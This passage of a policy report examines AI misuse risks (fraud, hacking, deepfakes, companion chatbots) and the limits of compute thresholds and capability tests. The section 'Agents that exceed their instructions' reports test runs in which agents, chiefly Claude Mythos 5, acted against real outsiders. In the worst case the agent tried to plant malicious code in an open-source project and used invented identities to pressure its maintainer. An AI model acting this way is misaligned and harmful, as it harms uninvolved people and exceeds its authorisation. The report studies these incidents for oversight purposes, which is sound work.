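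AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results are a better guide to what could happen if someone stole the model or a developer published the weights of an equally capable one. They don't show what a member of the public could do with the product. No security team was watching the network either, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

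The absence of defenders from the tests may matter most. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model succeeded in 100% of simple network attack tests, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% of tests on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. In tests of evasion, it scored 52%, about the same as the older model's 51%. A model that breaks in reliably but is only middling at evasion would probably do worse against an alert security team. Irregular concluded that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

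Even with these reservations, the marginal risk is clearly larger than it was in 2024. Skilled criminals and intelligence agencies could already break into well-defended companies. Older tools helped experts with parts of an attack, while these models carried out a whole attack for less than an expert earns in a day. If the safeguards failed or a model leaked, many more people could attempt attacks that used to require rare skills.

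The change has also been faster than AISI expected. AISI tracks the longest tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, task length would grow about 2.8 times at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second.

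OpenAI's safeguards can restrict only its own models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models trail closed ones on hacking tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. If that lag held, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra around the spring of 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. The assumption that defenders have the better tools still holds for now, because the strongest hacking models are closed and their developers can give defenders access first.

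### Agents that exceed their instructions

Fraud, pathogens and hacking all involve someone who wants to do harm. Unlike email or a search engine, an AI agent can also harm outsiders while carrying out a legitimate task someone gave it. The uplift method is harder to apply to these cases.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which the institute asked several models to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was the agent in nine of those runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in the other. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

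AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its 43 runs, but because these conditions were unusual, that rate is not a reasonable estimate for an office assistant. Judging by Anthropic's own records, serious incidents seem rare across its testing and training as a whole. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, although most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to cause such an incident.

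Mistaking the real people for characters in the exercise can't fully explain the model's behaviour. AISI's researchers replayed the incident in a simulation, so that no real person was at risk. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often continued the attack even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed the same inconsistency to a lesser degree. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better, but the researchers suspect that this was partly because it more often recognised that it was in a test, which makes good results from later models hard to interpret.

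The closest internet precedent is probably the Morris worm, which a graduate student, Robert Morris, released in 1988. It spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. Existing law could deal with him because he had deliberately sent the worm into other people's machines, and a court convicted him in 1990. By contrast, nobody at AISI or Anthropic decided to attack an open-source project. Mythos 5 also changed its approach when people objected, whereas a worm repeats the steps its author wrote. The defences that worked in July, careful code review and network monitoring, were old ones, but AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

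In 2023 this risk was mostly hypothetical. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, outside testers checked whether it could copy itself and gather resources without help, and found it ineffective. Most people used it through a chat window, where it could give bad advice but not open accounts or submit code.

### Sexual images and companion chatbots

Ordinary users suffer much more often from less spectacular harms. One of these, fake sexual images made without the victim's consent, was already clearly worse than with earlier technologies when Kapoor and colleagues wrote. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and an earlier bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of women. Open image models made this far easier for people without any skill, and made it possible to produce realistic images of a particular person. The researchers found considerable marginal risk and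 few good defences, since the models can run on a phone and nobody can recall them. Online platforms can still remove the images, and police can pursue those who distribute them.

This is a problem for OpenAI's 2023 comparison, though its critics don't usually raise it. The systems responsible were small image generators, not frontier models. They would fall below any plausible capability threshold, and better software at the frontier companies doesn't take them out of circulation.

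The risks of companion chatbots are harder to judge because, although people who use AI as a friend tend to report more loneliness, lonely people may be more likely to turn to chatbots in the first place. Suppose chatbots have no effect on loneliness, and 200 out of 1,000 young people are lonely. If half of those 200 use AI as a friend, compared with a quarter of the other 800, then 100 of the 300 users (33%) would be lonely, compared with 100 of the 700 non-users (14%).

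Experiments on chatbots and loneliness have had mixed results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, at least in the short term. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so those who were becoming lonelier may have used it more. Both findings could be right if a chatbot comforts people on the day they use it but gradually replaces time with other people.

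Researchers spent years on the same question about social media, where heavy users were often unhappier but it was unclear whether the use or the unhappiness came first. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott and colleagues (2020) tested this by paying randomly chosen Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. A similar experiment that paid regular users of companion chatbots to stop for a month would be much more informative than another survey.

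So far the pattern looks like social media's, with wide use among the young, an ambiguous link with loneliness, and a small number of terrible cases, some of which have reached the courts. One difference is that a chatbot writes its own replies in private, whereas social media users mostly see other people's posts, which others can also see and report. A dangerous chatbot conversation may therefore have no witness, but the company can change the chatbot's behaviour directly. The resemblance to social media is also a weak argument against regulation, because social media is itself regulated. Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms in December 2025, and the EU's Digital Services Act already imposes duties on the largest platforms.

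### Where the comparison holds

OpenAI's comparison was mostly reasonable for the language models of May 2023. GPT-4 made fraud cheaper to commit, but the fraud was of a familiar kind and existing defences still applied. Early trials found no large benefit to people planning biological attacks, although they could have missed a modest one. Models gave hackers little that existing tools didn't, and the models seldom had the means to act on their own. Fake sexual imagery was the clear exception, because open image generators had already made this old form of abuse much worse.

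As of December 2026, the comparison still holds fairly well for companion chatbots and probably for written fraud, though agents that can run a whole scam would save fraudsters more than better-written emails do. It still fails for sexual imagery. It no longer holds for hacking. A closed model with its safeguards on may add only a moderate risk today, but GPT-6.2 Astra's performance in the AISI test went well beyond what a search engine or a flaw-finding program could do for an unskilled attacker. The comparison also does not hold for agents that attack outsiders to complete a legitimate task, even though the known attempts have done little damage.

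Biological risk is the hardest to compare with the risks of earlier internet technologies. No trial has shown that AI lets novices make a dangerous pathogen, and the best laboratory evidence, from models more than a year old, is consistent with AI giving them no benefit. But the possible harm is so large that concluding the risk is commensurate with the internet's would require much stronger evidence than a failure to find a significant difference.

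## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

A law aimed at models like GPT-6.2 Astra has to identify them before anyone tests whether they can break into a network, and preferably before developers train them. Legislators have mostly used a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model gets extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and American rules have mostly used 10^26.

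A developer can estimate a model's training compute from two design choices:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training text). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

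Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula's estimate is nearly four times the EU's line but well below 10^26. It can be checked against hardware records. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours, and chips of that type can do just under 10^15 operations a second, so at full speed they would have done about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The formula's estimate therefore implies that Meta achieved about 35% of peak speed, which is plausible for a run of that size. If the two methods had disagreed by a factor of ten, an inspector would have had good reason to ask questions.

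Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N in the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, the base for DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so counting all of them would overstate its compute by a factor of about 18. The formula also covers only pretraining. Developers have to add the compute used in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many trial answers.

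### Why regulators chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using training compute. Because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, a law can require precautions during the run, such as protecting the weights from theft. Cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing its data or the model's design. Cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts most start-ups and universities. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental.

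They also consider compute hard to game. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model less useful, but using the same methods, it can't cut training compute without getting a weaker model.

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews ways to detect them. Cloud companies already keep billing records of chip use, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. Software can recognise AI training with about 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But it is less accurate when a developer splits a run between several cloud companies, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Ansari adds that the EU, US and UK have all relied on figures developers report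 themselves, with no independent technical check.

Training compute has historically been strongly linked to capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while shared improvements in method made training only 7.5 times more efficient. Below the frontier, however, the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. A compute threshold is therefore fairly good at identifying the next record-breaking model, but much worse at identifying one that matches an old record with far less compute.

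### Compute as a first filter

More training compute tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to bring more abilities, and more abilities tend to bring more risk. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler don't claim that compute measures danger. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the two would have a correlation of only about 0.5 (0.8^3).

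Heim and Koessler conclude that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The results should determine which safeguards the model needs. A regulator could demand a few precautions straight away, but the developer should be able to drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. Heim and Koessler compare this to American environmental assessments, which first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and investigate further only if it does. They think most AI rules, including those on biased hiring software, copyright and crime, shouldn't depend on compute at all.

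Estimated risk would be a better trigger for stricter rules than training compute if anyone could estimate it reliably. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can estimate the risk from a new AI model with anything like that confidence, so the paper also recommends using compute to decide which models to examine.

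Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Developers can also improve a finished model without adding to its training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes her complaint that such improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds".

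Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but misjudges the purpose of the thresholds and describes the existing laws inaccurately. They have a point. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to run some tests, which is a tolerable burden. But a threshold used only to filter models for testing can still miss dangerous ones. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, 20 of them dangerous, and a compute threshold selects 50 for testing, including 18 of the dangerous ones. Missing two may be acceptable. If better training methods then let eight more dangerous models fall below the threshold, the regulator would miss ten, but could still have 50 models to test and no sign that anything had changed. Hooker's critique is strongest on this point, and how much it matters depends on how fast training methods improve.

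### How a fixed line decays

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a developer that stays just below a threshold T can reach the ability that once required

T × g^t

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains "effective compute", which is the compute a developer uses multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, then two years after a law sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with just under that amount can do what would have taken about 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP at the start.

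The value of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single ability scale. To separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs, the researchers looked at three families of Llama models, in each of which Meta had used the same methods at different sizes. On average, a model's score rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of its compute. Scores at the frontier rose by about 0.297 points a year beyond what extra compute could explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives the equivalent yearly gain in log-compute, so g = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

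This estimate is very uncertain. The three families individually give values of about 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Other researchers get different answers partly because they measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an older study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, making g about 2.7. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far.

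GPT-6 Astra shows how much the choice matters. Our World in Data, citing the research nonprofit Epoch AI, puts its training compute at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest estimate for any model. The table shows how long it would take before somebody could train an equally able model below each of the two lines:

| Estimate | g per year | Below 10^26 FLOP | Below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 27 months | 55 months |
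| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 15 months | 30 months |
| MIRI | 60 | 7 months | 13 months |

MIRI's figure is the least reliable because it depends on subjective weights for the different levels of ability. But it does measure something close to what a regulator needs to know: how little compute others need to reproduce a dangerous ability after the first developer reaches it. Later developers can copy published methods and may be able to learn from a stronger model's answers, so they should progress faster than the first. Heim and Koessler expected compute to become a worse proxy gradually. But even at the middle estimate, a threshold of 10^26 could stop covering models as capable as today's strongest in little more than a year, which is quick by the standards of legislation.

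No single value of g fits every model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that over roughly a decade, training became about 3,360 times more efficient at large scale, but perhaps only 20 times more efficient for tiny models of around 10^16 FLOP. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so a single compute threshold can treat two equally capable models differently even on the day a law takes effect.

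On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier of capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The count includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, so Anthropic didn't get below 10^26 by leaving out post-training. A commenter there notes that "most" still allows the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to exceed that figure.

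McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models. Anthropic now favours 10^25. A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used to train leading models and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). His worry about costs is reasonable, but Anthropic's disclosure shows that some leading models are much closer to the proposed threshold than he assumed.

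Lowering the compute threshold helps only as long as inspectors can find the training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that, as training becomes more efficient, developers could build dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer chip were ever enough to train such a model, compute thresholds would probably stop working. Perplexity would avoid part of this problem because it measures how well a pretrained model predicts text, not how much compute its training used. However, Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning.

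### Ways to stay below the line

Progress in training methods makes a compute threshold less effective even if nobody tries to avoid it. Developers can also avoid it deliberately, and Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that could keep a capable model below the threshold: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a small model, and spending more compute on each answer.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. If a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then fine-tunes it on general text with another 2 × 10^25, the total exceeds 10^26, but a law with that threshold wouldn't cover the model if it counted only pretraining. The EU's AI Act counts all training meant to improve a model's abilities before deployment. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the first American threshold, at 10^26 FLOP, but didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted.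 President Trump has since revoked the order.

Counting all fine-tuning would be impractical, because at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggest counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They chose this figure because an improvement of about 2% in a model's prediction error is large enough to distinguish from chance. Prediction error is roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.15, so a 2% improvement takes about 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144).

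This rule would still miss some improvements. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on certain tasks using at most 1% of the pretraining compute. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting no post-training compute at all, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining. That was reasonable in 2024 but looks much less so now that more of the progress comes from post-training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

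Developers can also save training compute by reusing earlier models. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, and suggest that regulators allow for the saving. Regulators might then treat a student trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP as if it had used 2 × 10^26. But ten is near the top of the range. In one comparison, the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5, so applying the maximum to every student would put many weaker models over the threshold. Related techniques let a student surpass its teacher, or let a developer start reinforcement learning from an already trained system.

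Model expansion means training a small model and then enlarging it, so that the bigger model doesn't have to learn everything from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces training compute by 20% to 76%. With a 50% reduction, a model that would normally take 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would need only 7.5 × 10^25, and would fall below an American-style threshold of 10^26.

The fourth technique, using more inference compute, needs no extra training. A model can reason for longer, or write many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can usually replace about 99% of the training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and programming, this technique can replace even more training compute, but each answer then needs a larger increase in inference compute.

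That cost makes the trade unattractive for a chatbot with millions of users, but it might suit someone who needs only a few good answers. GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins in AISI's hardest test had a median cost of $168. If a model with far less training could do the same at 100 to 1,000 times the cost, a break-in would cost between $16,800 and $168,000, which a criminal gang hoping for a ransom of millions could afford. Nobody has shown that the trade works this well for hacking, but a threshold based only on training compute would miss it if it did.

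A law can account for fine-tuning and expansion by adding up all the compute that went into a model, provided the developer keeps honest records. Distillation is harder to account for because the teacher model may belong to another company. Inference compute is harder still because it depends on what users do after the developer has finished training the model.

In *Beyond Training*, a September paper on governing AI while people use it, Ansari (2026) finds that none of the main compute thresholds imposes any duties on inference. He considers the thresholds useful for identifying potentially capable models but insufficient on their own. He points to longer reasoning, software that gives a model tools and memory, and compression that lets a capable model run on ordinary computers. Each can make a model more useful, or more dangerous, without another large training run.

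Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor or restrict models in use and concludes that 15 rest on technology already in commercial operation. This means that a major provider uses the underlying technology, but it does not establish that a government could rely on it against somebody determined to cheat. None of the 20 is adequate against a hostile state running its own models, and fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model itself. Checking customers' identities is also harder for inference than for training, because a cloud company may have a handful of customers doing huge training runs but receives an enormous number of small inference requests. Monitoring those requests closely would intrude on users' privacy.

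### Export limits on computers and encryption

The US government has set numerical limits on computing power before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of fast computers, which could help other countries design nuclear weapons or break codes. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. From January 1996, exporters to countries such as China and Russia needed a licence to sell computers rated above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian ones.

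Ordinary computers soon reached the limit. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop was fast enough to fall under the export controls for dozens of countries, and Apple advertised it as a supercomputer. The government raised the civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. The 2002 limit was 27 times the limit six years earlier, an average increase of about 1.7 times a year. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

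The rating of a single machine was also a poor measure of what a buyer could do with several. In 1994 NASA engineers linked 16 ordinary processors into one system, and others built much larger clusters the same way. A buyer who couldn't import a supercomputer could assemble something similar from parts below the limit, much as an AI developer can combine a smaller training run with distillation or extra inference.

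The limits on encryption exports became outdated as attackers got better at breaking keys. For most of the 1990s, American companies could generally export encryption software only if it used short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. Netscape sold its web browser abroad with 40-bit keys, while Americans could get 128-bit ones. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one of the exported keys in about eight days using computers at his research institute and two universities. The government later allowed 56-bit keys under certain conditions, which made guessing about 65,000 times harder. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. The government dropped most of the limits in 2000.

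Foreign users of American software had weaker protection in the meantime. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade encryption. Setting a numerical limit on a technology can therefore harm the people who need it for defence, which Kapoor and Narayanan fear could happen with AI.

These precedents are good evidence that a fixed number goes out of date within a few years, but they don't justify abandoning compute thresholds. An exporter above the limit needed permission to sell, whereas a developer above Heim and Koessler's threshold would mainly have to report and test. If that threshold became outdated, it would burden harmless products less than an outdated export limit did, though it could still miss dangerous ones.

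Whether to raise or lower the threshold is also less clear for AI than it was for computers. Once shops everywhere sold fast computers, controlling them achieved little, so the government raised the limit. The falling price of compute is a similar reason to raise an AI threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $17.5 million in 2028, and more small developers would cross the threshold. But better training methods also allow models trained with less compute than the threshold to gain dangerous abilities, and raising it would exempt more of the models it was meant to catch.

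Officials in the 1990s could at least see when the limit was out of date, because manufacturers published the speed of their machines. AI developers mostly keep their training compute secret. According to Our World in Data, about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. Regulators who relied on public information learned only after Anthropic released its 2026 models that many of them were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

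## Testing for dangerous abilities directly

Even a regulator with complete records of training compute would not know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen unless somebody tested it. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The leading developers run such evaluations before major releases and have published policies that tie stricter safeguards to the results. These policies are the closest anyone has come to specifying the capability threshold that OpenAI left undefined in 2023.

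### From a disaster to a test score

Test designers start with a disaster and work backwards, setting out the steps that could lead to it and what each one requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages, from the first idea to release. The designers then look for the step at which most would-be attackers fail today, because a model that helps only with the easy steps adds little danger. For a beginner, the hard step might be working out why a laboratory procedure has gone wrong.

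The next step is to test the bottleneck ability. Testers can't let a model help make a real weapon, so they use a stand-in, such as a set of troubleshooting questions from specialists. OpenAI gives each of its automated tests an "indicative threshold", a score, set in advance, at which the model may have crossed the capability threshold. Its safety advisers can then ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to get dangerous help from the model.

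A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability unless the testers tried hard to get a high one, an effort researchers call elicitation. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. If the company planned to publish the weights, it would also train the model further on dangerous tasks, because an attacker could do the same. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since someone may later find a better method.

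Even a low success rate can be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a model breaks into a network in 5% of attempts. Someone who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.95^50). Repeated attempts work for hacking, where the attacker can see at once whether each one succeeded, but much less well for a pathogen, where each attempt could take months.

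Finally, testers have to decide which results rule the ability in or out. One success shows that a model can do the task, but failures prove much less. If a model fails 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be nearly 14%, at 95% confidence (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 failures in a row.

Those figures allow only for chance, and testers also need a margin for improvements made before the next test. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set this margin at a factor of six in effective compute, so the tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still that far from being dangerous. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, better methods alone would use up that margin in a year. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that it dropped the figure in October 2024 because its techniques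 couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. The company also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.

### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An ability reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of risk. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. The comparison below uses OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July.

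| Danger | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps a novice make a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help | Significantly helps people with basic training make a weapon that could be catastrophic; or replaces the rare experts needed for a new one |
| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Does the same against many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | No separate threshold |
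| AI research | Equals a skilled mid-career assistant for every researcher | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 | Replaces the whole research staff, or doubles the pace of progress |

Anthropic's lack of a hacking threshold is odd, because Amodei's main evidence for binding rules is an Anthropic model's hacking ability. Anthropic and OpenAI also set very different thresholds for AI research. If AI tripled a laboratory's rate of progress, the laboratory would be well over Anthropic's threshold but, judged by speed alone, still short of OpenAI's Critical level.

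Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, they cover weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research, among other dangers. The company also builds in a margin by setting "alert thresholds", test results that indicate a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing.

OpenAI has since scaled back its policy on two of the abilities that Altman suggested testing for in 2023. It removed persuasion in 2025 because the risks didn't meet its definition of severe harm, although Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own policy the same year. OpenAI also moved self-replication to a list of abilities that need more research before it can set a threshold. Anthropic had downgraded its own self-replication threshold in 2024 after deciding that the level it first chose didn't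 justify stricter safeguards.

OpenAI closely tracks only abilities it can measure. This is sensible for a testing programme, but it means a danger can go without a threshold because nobody has a good test for it. Its choice of baseline is better. For biology, it compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so small increases from one model to the next can't add up unnoticed.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and EU rules on frontier AI. The framework uses a second, much lower definition of severe harm, which is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Yet its upper two tiers for hacking and biological weapons describe almost the same abilities as High and Critical. If the amount of harm determined the ability thresholds, those thresholds should have been lower too. Companies seem instead to choose recognisable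 milestones, such as helping a novice, and nobody can calculate how many deaths each milestone corresponds to.

### Scores that depend on the setup

A legal threshold needs a score that two competent testers would agree on. ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive puzzles, shows how difficult that is. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. A legal threshold of 85% would have covered the model only on the adapted setup.

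Tests for dangerous abilities have the same problem as ARC-AGI-3, although ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a dangerous ability. A standard setup makes models easy to compare but may understate what a determined attacker could get a model to do. An adapted setup comes closer to showing the model's full ability, but its result also depends partly on the testers' skill and budget. A developer that wants to stay below a legal threshold also has little reason to look for the setup that gives the highest score.

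OpenAI handles some of this uncertainty by treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule out that the model has crossed it. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. As a legal rule, this would put the burden of proof on the developer, much as a licence does. It would also reward developers for inventing better tests, since a good test could free a harmless model from strict duties. But a careless developer could run a weak test and claim that a low score ruled out the danger, so someone other than the developer would have to judge the test.

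### Tests that expire

In March 2026, when ARC-AGI-3 was new, people could solve all its puzzles and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its adapted setup, scored too high for the test to show whether another model was better. If a legislature had written the test into a bill in March, the test could easily have become useless before the bill passed.

Dangerous-capability tests become less useful in the same way. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which discusses the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. A saturated test can no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

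METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has a measure that should last longer because it has no maximum score. METR's researchers defined it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have a model attempt the same ones. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fit a curve of roughly this form:

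success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, k sets how steeply the success rate falls as t grows, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so a model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in minutes.

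The measure still depends on having tasks that are long enough. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, longer than most of those tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which is over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. Because the range includes 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was above or below a legal threshold set there.

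METR added longer tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' AI research abilities were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Longer tests also take a lot of expert time to build. For a test of 50 tasks that take 30 hours each, having three experts attempt every task would require 4,500 hours of work, more than two years for one person. If the test took a year to build and horizons doubled every four months, they would grow eightfold before it was ready.

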